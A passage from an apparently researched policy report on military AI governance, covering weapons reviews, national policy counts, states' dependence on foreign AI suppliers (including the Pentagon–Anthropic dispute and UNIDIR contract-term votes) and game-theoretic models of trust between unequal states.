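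The true number of states that review their weapons is probably higher. States tend to keep reviews secret, a single official can carry one out without leaving a public trace, and some governments may have started since 2019. But even if 40 states now review their weapons, more than three-quarters of the parties to the Protocol do not. The known reviewers include the United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol and conduct reviews as a matter of policy. India, Pakistan and Türkiye have not joined either, so Article 36 does not bind them.

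This shortfall is older than military AI and has more than one cause. Collecting the technical evidence is expensive, and AI makes it more so, as The Strategist points out. Yet Japan and South Korea, both wealthy parties to the Protocol, were not on record in 2019 either. In 2022 they joined Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States in proposing to the CCW good practices on autonomous weapons, including legal reviews. Australia has also convened a series of expert meetings on reviewing such weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third, held in Geneva.

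### What the tracker counts

The *Global Military AI Tracker* gives the broadest picture of use and policy together. Its count of 9 June 2026 found 73 active countries, of which 54 had a strategy or policy and 19, about a quarter, did not.

The tracker covers countries in or near the top 50 by military spending or number of troops, all countries that academic writers class as middle powers, and any other country with documented defence AI activity. A small state is therefore usually listed only if it is active in defence AI, and one with a policy but no systems is left out. The tracker omits roughly 120 members of the UN, so it cannot show what share of the world's governments have a policy.

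The researchers worked from official announcements, defence journalism and think-tank studies, mostly from 2024 to 2026, so they would miss a secret purchase. They counted partnerships with developers of large AI models, foreign suppliers of narrower systems such as counter-drone software, and home-grown programmes. Some of the home-grown programmes are drone projects in which AI's role is uncertain. Some of the 19 countries without a policy may therefore have little to regulate yet.

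The 54 policies are the weaker half of the count, because a general national AI strategy can qualify. Governments use the same loose standard. Participants in the 2025 consultations cited the strategies of at least eight countries, including Kenya and Viet Nam, but some of these documents deal with AI in general and might cover the armed forces only by extension.

The tracker does not record whether a country has procurement rules, reviews or training. If the 2019 figure for weapons reviews is still roughly right, at least 35 of the 54 countries have a strategy or policy but no publicly known procedure for reviewing weapons. The gap between use and working rules is therefore probably wider than the figure of 19 suggests.

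### What officials give as the causes

Officials at the consultations said that one cause was a shortage of staff. Afina found in 2024 that some armed forces have a team for AI, but others, perhaps most, have a few staff who handle all emerging technologies, including the protection of infrastructure such as power grids against cyberattacks. The same officer may have to review a supplier's test report and draft a speech for the UN in New York. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, likewise notes in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that many states lack the resources or expertise to participate meaningfully in governance talks.

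Ministries also rotate those few people between posts, and without good records their successors have to start again. Several states said in 2025 that this loss of institutional memory made it hard for them to make international commitments. Afina's account of Latin America and the Caribbean suggests that often nobody outside government can fill the gap. Participants there saw no established community of experts across the region, and some governments consult mainly their defence colleges.

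Some states had no ministry or department with both formal responsibility for military AI and the capacity to discuss it. When organisers invited two ministries of the same government, the two sometimes quarrelled. Differences in expertise make this worse, since a foreign ministry that has followed the talks for years and a defence ministry that has just bought its first system may develop competing policies.

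A lack of money limits all of this. Participants mentioned low funding and poor digital infrastructure, and worried that cuts in foreign aid would leave nobody to pay for training. In Asia and the Pacific, institutes that might have helped also reported funding problems.

The work that armed forces do can also make a policy harder to write. In much of Latin America the main threat is organised crime, and soldiers may support the police or guard borders. Elsewhere they provide disaster relief or stop illegal fishing. A strategy written for war would miss most of this work. A facial recognition system at a border post may pass back and forth between the army and the police, with human rights law applying more often than the law of war. Before such a state can write a policy on "military" AI, it has to decide which agencies the policy covers, and it can't get that answer from a foreign template.

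In 2024 many African governments deliberately delayed their own AI strategies so that they could build on the African Union's continental strategy, adopted that June. Many African strategies, or first steps towards them, date from 2024 and 2025, and participants partly credited the REAIM consultations.

These explanations come from officials whom the organisers invited, and Afina does not count how many states reported each problem. Officials also have a reason to stress shortages of money and staff, which other governments might provide, over a lack of interest at home. A poor state may be unable to hire engineers, but naming a responsible office or requiring handover notes costs very little. Where a government has not taken such steps for years, low priority is a better explanation than poverty.

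### States without a policy by choice

A state can reasonably give military AI policy a low priority. Costa Rica has no army, so it puts peaceful uses of AI first and has little need for rules on training weapon operators. Rachel Adams said at the Seoul summit that people in many African countries worry more about losing jobs to AI than about its military uses, according to a summary of her talk in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Bridging the AI Divide*. A finance minister who funds schools before a military AI office may be doing what voters want.

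Other governments object to the idea of a framework for use. Several states, many of them in Latin America and the Caribbean, welcomed AI for logistics, recruitment and the protection of civilians, but argued in 2025 that increased lethality cannot count as an opportunity in a discussion about responsibility. A government that wants to ban a weapon may well think that rules for using it responsibly would legitimize it. By contrast, some states said that adopting military AI within the law was the responsible course in today's wars.

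Latin American governments disagree about how to govern military AI. In 2024 Brazil, Chile and Mexico concentrated on legal requirements and technical solutions, while Costa Rica put more weight on a political process that would produce new norms. Some other governments wanted regulation but feared that prohibitions would limit their ability to respond to armed groups that use AI.

A state may also cover military AI in other policies or laws. Some governments include AI in a national security strategy or defence plan, and some rely on data-protection and cybersecurity laws. These may be enough for an army that uses AI only in its office software.

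Some policy documents are more likely than others to be missing by choice. A government that wants a ban on autonomous weapons has good reason not to publish a strategy for using them. But it still needs to review any target-ranking program its army buys and train the officers who use it. If it is party to the Protocol, it has already accepted the duty to review. A government can support a ban and still have an AI policy, as Pakistan does with its national AI policy.

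A government may lack a policy on military AI because it has never discussed the subject, rather than because it decided against having one. Participants from Asia and the Pacific said that the subject often lacked urgency because few people in their region had heard much about it. Even a decision against a policy can become outdated without any minister noticing, for example when a supplier adds target recognition to the army's existing drones in a routine update.

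## What states depend on when they buy military AI from abroad

A ministry can apply its rules only to what it knows about a system. When it buys military AI from abroad, the supplier usually knows and controls much more than the ministry does. The company may keep the training data, write the updates and run the servers. For as long as the state uses the system, it then depends on that company and on the government with authority over it.

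### What the supplier knows before the sale

An importing state may at first see only a demonstration and a summary of results, while the supplier knows what data it used to train the system, which tests it ran and how earlier versions failed. Afina reports that participants in the 2025 consultations wanted to know what they could expect companies to disclose about testing, data sources, privacy and synthetic data, which a computer generates to stand in for real recordings. They also wanted the buying state to run tests itself, or at least approve them, especially when the supplier is foreign.

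Some of the missing information does not exist yet. If a supplier has never flown its drones over the buyer's terrain, nobody knows how well they work there until someone tests them on site.

### How hidden quality can drive out good systems

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can break down when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example was used cars. The illustration below applies his idea to military AI, using invented numbers.

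Suppose a reliable system is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 70 to supply, while an unreliable one is worth 20 and costs 10. Half of the systems on offer are reliable, but the buyer cannot tell which. The average system is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, so the buyer will pay at most 60. Suppliers of reliable systems would lose at least 10 on every sale, so they leave the market. The buyer then knows that only unreliable systems remain and will pay at most 20.

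Both sides lose from this. Selling a reliable system at any price between 70 and 100 would have given the buyer and supplier a combined gain of 30, while selling an unreliable one gives them only 10. If at least five in eight systems were reliable, the buyer would pay 70 or more and the suppliers of reliable systems would stay, so the market would not break down.

Now suppose the buyer can test a system before paying, and suppliers do not offer systems they expect to fail. If the test costs 15, the buyer gains 100 − 70 − 15 = 15 from buying a reliable system, which is better than 10. If the test costs 40, the buyer would lose 10 on the same purchase, so it does not test and the reliable suppliers stay away. Testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 20.

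This result depends on bad suppliers staying away. If they offer their systems anyway, the buyer needs two tests on average to find a reliable one. At 15 each, the tests use up the whole gain of 30. Charging suppliers for failed tests would discourage such offers.

In the model, the capacity gap is a difference in what states pay to test a system. A state with its own engineers and test range might pay 15, while one that has to hire foreign specialists and borrow a range might pay 40. Even with the same suppliers, only the state with the cheaper test gets reliable systems.

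### Where arms sales differ from the model

Arms suppliers are few, and most want to sell again. A company whose air-defence software fails in a war may lose customers around the world, so it has a reason to be honest about what the software can do. That incentive is weaker when failures are hard to see. An army may never learn that its targeting program overlooked a missile launcher, and if it does, it may well keep the failure secret from other buyers.

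Governments also buy for reasons other than quality. A purchase may strengthen an alliance or come with a cheap loan, and a state under attack may knowingly take an untested system because it cannot wait for a better one.

Guarantees help buyers, but they are harder to enforce when the supplier is in another country. Participants in the consultations pointed out that buyers from the global South may have no effective legal recourse against a foreign supplier if the contract leaves liability after the sale unclear.

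Unlike a used car, an AI system can also change after the sale, with every update. Economists call this kind of problem moral hazard, meaning that one party can act after the deal in ways the other cannot see. The used-car model explains well why low-cost testing matters at the time of purchase, but testing a system once and relying on the result for ten years addresses only part of the problem.

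### Which contract terms buyers chose

UNIDIR's tabletop exercise forced participants to choose among the protections a buyer might want. The three systems they had two months to buy were:

- an electronic-warfare system to disrupt the adversary's radio, infrared and radar signals;
- a swarm of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that navigate with AI and track the adversary's smuggling (sea vehicles in the Asia-Pacific consultation, aircraft elsewhere);
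- a decision-support system to upgrade existing battle-management software, including for decisions to use force.

State delegates and invited outside experts discussed ten measures in groups. Each person then voted for the three measures they would put first, separately for each purchase. UNIDIR had defined the measures in advance:

1. Legal reviews: the contract requires regular checks against international law.
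2. Performance reviews: the contract requires regular checks of precision, usefulness and consistency.
3. Third-party review: an outside body regularly audits the system.
4. Maintenance: the supplier hands over all maintenance to the buyer, including retraining.
5. Decommissioning: the supplier hands over the system's retirement to the buyer, including disposal and the deletion of data.
6. Information: the buyer gets full access to training data, test methods and laboratory history.
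7. Forensics: the parties set up technical means of investigating incidents and agree who does what.
8. Reliability: the supplier is responsible for keeping the system reliable throughout its life.
9. Vulnerabilities: the supplier must disclose weaknesses that it discovers after the sale.
10. Backdoor: the supplier keeps a way into the system to look for new weaknesses.

The regions had different numbers of voters, so UNIDIR converted the votes into percentages of each region's total for each purchase. Each person chose three measures, so no measure could get more than 33.3 per cent, and an even spread would give each one 10 per cent.

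Votes for the electronic-warfare system, in per cent:

| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | 13.3 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Performance reviews | 12.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 20.8 | 15.2 |
| Third-party review | 2.2 | 0 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Maintenance | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
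| Decommissioning | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Information | 20.7 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Forensics | 3.7 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| Reliability | 15.6 | 18.9 | 13.3 | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| Vulnerabilities | 11.1 | 14.7 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| Backdoor | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Votes for the surveillance swarm, in per cent:

| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
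|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 25.0 | 10.6 |
| Performance reviews | 16.7 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Third-party review | 4.5 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 15.2 | 8.7 | 3.1 | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Decommissioning | 3.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Information | 15.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| Forensics | 6.1 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Reliability | 22.7 | 23.9 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 22.7 |
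| Vulnerabilities | 5.3 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Backdoor | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0 | 4.5 |

Votes for the decision-support system, in per cent:

| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Performance reviews | 10.9 | 12.6 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
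| Third-party review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Decommissioning | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Information | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Forensics | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Backdoor | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The regions agreed most closely on legal reviews for the decision-support system, giving them between 16 and 19 per cent. Participants explained that the system's advice could directly affect civilians. The regions agreed almost as closely on performance reviews for the swarm.

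Afina's written summary makes the regions look more alike than the figures do. It describes access to information and consistent reliability as priorities across regions for the decision-support system. But access to information received only 3.2 per cent in Europe and North America, and reliability received just 7.4 per cent in two regions. The summary also counts third-party review of the electronic-warfare system among the measures with little support anywhere, although such review tied for second place in Europe and North America.

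African participants gave maintenance a weight of about 15 to 17 per cent for every purchase, while Europeans and North Americans gave it about 3 per cent. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East also valued maintenance, explaining that government agencies do much of the research in their region. But most of those who wanted to take over maintenance said they lacked the people and technology to do it.

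UNIDIR deliberately included some measures that conflict with one another. For example, a supplier can hardly guarantee the reliability of a system it no longer maintains. Participants also wanted suppliers to disclose new weaknesses, but almost none would give suppliers a backdoor to look for such weaknesses. Outside auditors could supply missing expertise, but participants worried about secrecy, so they suggested vetting the auditors or giving the job to another government body or to parliament.

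UNIDIR warns that the shares indicate what participants at the consultations put first, not regional positions. The small number of voters is another reason for caution. The percentages fit about 45 voters in Africa but only 8 to 11 each in Latin America and the Caribbean and in Europe and North America, where a single vote counted for three or four percentage points. The European and North American figures for the decision-support system total 93.4, so a couple of votes seem to be missing.

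In the second half of the exercise, participants reviewed an incident in which the system worked as intended but caused unintended harm, and later malfunctioned. They asked for kill switches, zones around sensitive sites where the system would not operate, and clear rules on who pays for damage. The European and North American consultation skipped this half for lack of time.

### What the supplier controls after delivery

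After delivery, the supplier's control depends mostly on where the model runs. If it runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can change, slow or stop it at any time. If the army has a copy on its own computers, the supplier may be unable to reach that copy, but it still decides whether to make a new version and how that version will behave.

Some armies will use a third company's cloud, which often brings in another government as well. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) points to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world, including in the buyer's own capital. Servers can also become targets. Gupta notes that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war that began in February 2026.

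An army that refuses an update from its supplier keeps the version it has tested, along with any weaknesses the update would have fixed. If it accepts, it runs software that it has not tested and that may need a new weapons review.

A buyer may also need the supplier's consent to repair or improve what it has bought. According to Gupta, India bought French Rafale fighters without the source code for their radar, mission computer and electronic-warfare equipment, so it needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. The aircraft still fly, so France has more control over how India improves them than over whether India can use them. The same restriction would be a bigger problem with AI, because a model may need retraining whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

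Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", by which a supplier could slow a system's responses, reduce its accuracy or replace it with an older version, then deny having done so. A buyer might blame the poor results on jamming. Gupta gives no example of a supplier doing this, but the possibility is a reason to keep testing a system while it is in service.

### When the supplier's government steps in

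In March 2025 the United States paused its intelligence sharing with Ukraine. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause on 5 March. He said President Trump had doubted whether President Zelensky was committed to the peace process, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Freezes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine* (2025). Superville and Klepper reported in *Trump administration pauses flow of intelligence to Ukraine* that other officials said the same day that the pause might be short because talks were going well.

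A day later, Ukraine lost access to commercial satellite images that the US government had bought, including images from the company Maxar (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, 2025, *Russia conducts another massive aerial attack on Ukraine overnight*). Because the US government was the customer, Ukraine probably had no contract of its own to invoke.

Accounts of the damage differ. American sources said the pause affected warnings of incoming Russian drones and missiles, according to Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine affects info* (2025), which cites The New York Times. A few days later, officials quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing* said the United States was not withholding anything that could help Ukraine defend itself and that Starlink satellite internet remained active. Washington may have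 narrowed the pause between the two reports.

The US pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine ended on 11 March, after Ukraine signalled it was open to a 30-day ceasefire, according to Carleton University's *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine*. Washington had also suspended military aid, which it restored on the same day as intelligence sharing, so it is unclear how much the loss of intelligence alone influenced Kyiv. The two suspensions together seem to have worked as leverage within about a week.

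Ukraine's case is relevant even though it was not buying an AI system from the United States, because targeting software needs recent pictures. A government that withholds them can make the software nearly useless without changing it. According to Gupta, the imaging company Planet Labs stopped releasing most pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone in 2026 at the White House's request.

A company can also act without its government. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, had decided not to activate the service there. Buying from China would still leave a state exposed to leverage. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's security services, so Chinese suppliers, like American ones, answer first to their own government.

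### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Even the US military, the strongest buyer, has said it fears a supplier's influence. From the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage sensitive systems. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

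On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favor in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The court found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users type into it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. The limits on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The court concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, noting that Michael had written "we are very close here" about a contract a day after the formal designation.

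A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a case about a designation under a different law. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the contract allowed (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

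The two courts disagreed about the law and how to judge the government's reasons, but the technical facts are compatible. Anthropic cannot change the copy the Pentagon already runs, but it decides how the next version will behave. A buyer can test that version for unwanted refusals and will find them only if its testers think of the right requests.

The California ruling gives some reason to doubt that the Pentagon feared sabotage, but the case shows more clearly what protects a buyer. The Pentagon had copies that the supplier could not reach, its own testers, several other American suppliers and a law under which it threatened to compel the company to cooperate. Few importing states have even two of these. As Gupta points out, Anthropic could also defend itself in an American court, but a foreign army that lost access to a model because of such a dispute could not count on the same protection.

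### When an adversary buys the same system

Participants in the 2025 consultations feared that a company might sell them a system and then sell the same one to an adversary. Afina reports that they thought contract clauses might prevent this, but only case by case.

Selling the same system to a buyer's adversary is especially harmful when the system is AI. An adversary that owns the same target-recognition program can privately test camouflage against it until the program misses a vehicle. If the supplier trains new versions on its customers' data, each army's data may also improve the system its enemy receives.

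A clause against such sales is hard for a small buyer to get and harder to enforce, because the supplier would be giving up a market and the buyer may not learn of a secret sale until a war. The clause also doesn't cover shared infrastructure. Gupta notes that two states at war could both rely on the same cloud company, and no rule obliges the company to stay neutral or give notice before it cuts one of them off. Gupta's case is hypothetical, and the participants described something they feared rather than something that had happened.

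### Retirement and the questions to ask before signing

When an army retires an AI system, someone has to delete its data, cancel passwords and other credentials, close remote access and make sure nobody reuses the model (Argüello 2026, *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*). A supplier that ran the system may hold years of records of where the army patrolled and what it searched for. The buyer can demand that the supplier delete these records but may be unable to check that it did.

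Decommissioning never got more than 6.5 per cent of the votes in UNIDIR's exercise. That is understandable for officials with two months to buy equipment for a war. But a buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so a ministry that negotiates decommissioning terms later will probably get worse ones.

Irma Argüello, who chairs the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, spoke at the UN's talks on military AI in Geneva on 16 June 2026. In the version she published in July, she proposed five questions that a state should be able to answer before it signs a contract:

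1. Who controls updates and remote access, and can the provider change, suspend or degrade the system after delivery?
2. Which foreign laws, export controls, sanctions or government orders could affect the system?
3. Can the state audit, test and explain the system, and what records will it get?
4. After an incident or misuse, who reports it, who investigates and who can stop the system?
5. Can the state leave without losing abilities it needs, or does the contract lock it in?

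Argüello also recommends that buyers examine subcontractors, dependence on cloud services and the provider's access to data. Much of this work depends more on lawyers who read contracts closely than on engineers, so a state with little technical capacity could start with it. But testing and explaining the system requires both lawyers and engineers.

A buyer may know what it depends on and still have no alternative. Before 2025, any Ukrainian official could have said that Washington was able to cut off intelligence, but Ukraine would still have used it because it had nothing as good. A buyer may also lack the bargaining power to get a better contract. Even then, a ministry that knows its dependencies can see where it needs a reserve.

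Argüello also argues that states should be able to evaluate and supervise military AI before anyone helps them acquire sensitive systems. This is sound advice in peacetime, but a state under attack will probably buy before it has those abilities. Producer states could also use the principle as a polite reason to refuse a sale.

### Several suppliers, open weights and local maintenance

Buying from several suppliers helped Ukraine to some extent when it lost American satellite imagery in March 2025. Meduza reports that Kyiv still had access to other satellite images. According to United24 Media's *US Halts Intelligence Sharing, Leaving Ukraine Vulnerable to Drone and Missile Strikes*, Valerii Kondratiuk, a former head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said the loss was not critical because European companies had their own satellites, though he qualified this.

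Using several suppliers helps less with the most capable AI models, because the companies that make them are in one or two countries. An army that has contracts with two American companies is safer if one of them fails or refuses to supply it, but not if the US government orders both to stop. Each extra supplier also means another system to test. Gupta adds that using several suppliers blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong.

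An open-weight model cannot be switched off from abroad, and it stays the same until the army changes it, which removes most of the moral hazard. But its quality is still partly hidden, and no contract obliges anyone to keep the model reliable or disclose its weaknesses. An adversary can also download the same model, so the risk that a supplier will serve both sides becomes a certainty. Participants in the consultations valued open-source AI because it is accessible to the global South but worried about who else would get it.

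Local maintenance is the hardest of the three for most importing states, as participants in the exercise admitted. The Rafale case suggests that skilled technicians also need the source code or model weights and the right to change them. In a more modest and realistic version, the supplier trains a few local engineers to retrain the model on local data and does the more difficult work itself.

Some governments go further and build their own systems, but Gupta considers this a more expensive form of dependence. Gupta reports that 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and that the more than 38,000 AI chips deployed under its national programme are all foreign. Some kinds of dependence are more dangerous than others, however, a difference Gupta overlooks. If the United States stopped selling chips to India, those already in Indian data centres would presumably keep working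 for years, whereas a cloud service or satellite feed can stop the same day. A ministry that can afford to own only some of its systems should own the ones its forces need on the first day of a war, and can more safely rent the rest.

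## How unequal capability makes states harder to reassure

A buyer can write its fears about a supplier into a contract, but a state that fears a better-armed neighbour has only the neighbour's promises and whatever evidence it can find that the neighbour will keep them. The capacity gap makes reassurance harder because a weaker state often needs more confidence before it can safely rely on a promise and is less able to check whether the other side is keeping it.

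### How much confidence a state needs

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd asks when states that mistrust each other can still cooperate. In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, he defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

Suppose two neighbouring states promise to keep drones that choose their own targets away from their shared border. Each can comply or secretly cheat. A state's payoff is R if both comply, T if it cheats while the other complies, P if both cheat, and S if it complies while the other cheats. Let p be its confidence that the other will comply. If states that prefer mutual cooperation comply and all others cheat, p also measures trust in Kydd's sense.

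Complying is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and cheating is worth pT + (1 − p)P. If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, a state does at least as well by complying when

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Here P − S is what a state loses by complying when its neighbour does not, and R − T is what it gains by complying when its neighbour does.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so a state complies if it thinks its neighbour is at least as likely to comply as to cheat. If a neighbour's cheating would hurt the weaker state far more, so that S = −8, the weaker state's threshold rises to 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

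Cheating could hurt the weaker state more because that state would detect it later and have less to respond with. A state with good sensors and its own drone industry might detect the first forbidden drone within hours and send its own within days. A weaker neighbour might lose several border posts before it understood what was attacking them.

The weaker state's doubts can also stop the stronger state from complying. Suppose the weaker state is 70 per cent confident that the stronger one will comply, which is too little for it to comply itself. The stronger state needs only 50 per cent confidence, but if it realises that its neighbour will cheat out of fear, it has no reason to comply either. Each ends up with a payoff of 1 when both could have had 4. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which two states that want nothing from each other arm because neither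 can be sure of the other.

### Promises that cost a weak state nothing

A weaker state does not always need more confidence. If it has no autonomous weapons and no prospect of getting any, it gives up nothing by promising not to use them. If a producer state breaks the same promise, the weaker state is no worse off than it would be without an agreement. S then equals P, and the threshold falls to zero. This may be one reason Costa Rica and Sierra Leone could support a draft treaty on autonomous weapons without first settling how much they trusted the producers.

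A weaker state needs more trust before it will cooperate if cooperation exposes it to harm. It might have to share data on its forces, admit foreign inspectors, cancel an order for counter-drone equipment or leave a border lightly guarded. Some agreements don't expose it in this way, so an account of the capacity gap that treats every agreement as risky for the weaker state will predict too much distrust.

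### When the stronger state prefers to cheat

If T is instead 5 for the producer state, with its other payoffs unchanged, the producer gains more from cheating a compliant neighbour than from joint compliance. If the neighbour complies, the producer gets 5 by cheating and 4 by complying. If the neighbour cheats, the producer gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Cheating always gives the producer one more, so it will not comply even if it fully trusts the neighbour to comply.

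A lead in military AI could create such payoffs, for instance if a few weeks of undetected drone operations would settle a border dispute for good. But nobody can observe a government's payoffs, and a wide capacity gap does not prove that a producer has payoffs of this kind. The weaker side can't infer them from promises either, because a producer with T = 5 makes exactly the same promises as one with T = 3.

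A producer that would gain from cheating once may still keep its word if it expects to need its partner again. Suppose the weaker state stops cooperating for good once it catches the producer cheating. Let T be the producer's yearly payoff from cheating undetected, R its payoff when both sides cooperate, P its payoff without an agreement, and d the weight it gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. The producer keeps its word if d is at least (T − R) / (T − P). With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 1, that is 1/4, which even a fairly impatient government would meet. But a producer that hardly needs its partner does nearly as well without an agreement. If its P is 3.75, d must be at least 0.8. The threat also works only if the weaker state finds out about the cheating.

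The philosopher Martin Hollis held that people who care only about their own payoffs can never really trust one another, because trust requires someone to pass up a gain. Nicholas Wheeler (2008), a scholar of international relations, considers this a powerful criticism of Kydd. In Kydd's account, a trustworthy state gives up nothing, since it prefers joint cooperation anyway.

The criticism matters for the producer with T = 5, whose leaders might comply against their interest if they feel bound by a promise or by law. A defender of Kydd could reply that such leaders value keeping their word, so their true T is lower. That reply keeps the arithmetic consistent but makes the model harder to test, because any behaviour then fits some set of payoffs. A weaker state faces much the same practical problem either way, because it has to judge the producer's character or its interests from outside.

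### Why small first steps reassure the weak less

Kydd proposes that states overcome mistrust through costly signals, which are steps that a state with bad intentions would not want to take. He concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for joint cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the version of this argument in his 2005 book, in which two states first make a small deal and then a large one.

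In their version, a cooperative state gets 2 from joint cooperation, 1 from cheating a partner that complies, 0 if both cheat and −1 if only its partner cheats. A hostile state gets 1 from joint cooperation and 2 from cheating a partner that complies, and its other payoffs are the same. Let t be the trust each state starts with, and let α be the size of the small deal compared with the large one. Assume a state that cheats on the small deal gets no large deal.

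A hostile state can cheat in the small deal, for an expected payoff of 2αt, or comply at first to win the large deal and cheat on that, for an expected payoff of t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α. Cheating at once is the better choice if α is at least 2t, and good behaviour in the small deal is evidence of cooperative intent only under that condition. A cooperative state expects t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α from complying and tα from cheating. If t is below 0.5, it complies only if α is at most 2t / (1 − 2t).

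With trust at t = 0.2, the small deal has to be between 0.4 and 0.67 times the size of the large one. Some suitable size exists however low trust is, which is Kydd's main reason for optimism, but the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. At t = 0.05 it runs from 0.10 to 0.11, and real governments could easily miss it.

An unequal pair may have no range of small deals that works as a test. If the weaker state loses five times as much when its partner cheats, and t stays at 0.2, it will accept a small deal only up to about 0.1 of the large one. A hostile producer would behave well on a deal that small in order to cheat on the large one later. The weaker state would therefore learn nothing about the producer from its good behavior.

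That result depends on both states taking the same step at the same time. If the producer acts first and alone, the weaker state can watch without risk. Mikhail Gorbachev did something like this in the late 1980s, when he cut Soviet forces in Europe without waiting for the West to make an equal cut. Kydd treats this as a successful case of reassurance.

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-deal model in a laboratory, with people playing the cooperative and hostile states for real incentives. Good behaviour in the first round did reassure partners, and it worked best when the stakes were neither tiny nor large, as Kydd expected. But players cooperated much less often than his theory predicts, and pairs of cooperative players often ended up competing anyway. Low initial trust also made cooperation much rarer, whereas Kydd thought well-chosen steps could overcome it. States might do better than laboratory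 players because they have intelligence services and advisers. But the researchers told players what each outcome was worth, an advantage governments don't have.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

A state that produces military AI and wants to reassure its neighbours would struggle to show them anything as clear as Gorbachev's tank withdrawals, which Western governments could watch.

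In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some weapons are easier to limit by treaty than others. They studied how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of 24 weapon technologies, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. When the military and civilian versions look alike, a treaty partner has to inspect more closely to catch cheating. When a technology is widely used, close inspection also exposes things the treaty does not cover.

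| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on watching from a distance or on limited visits |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

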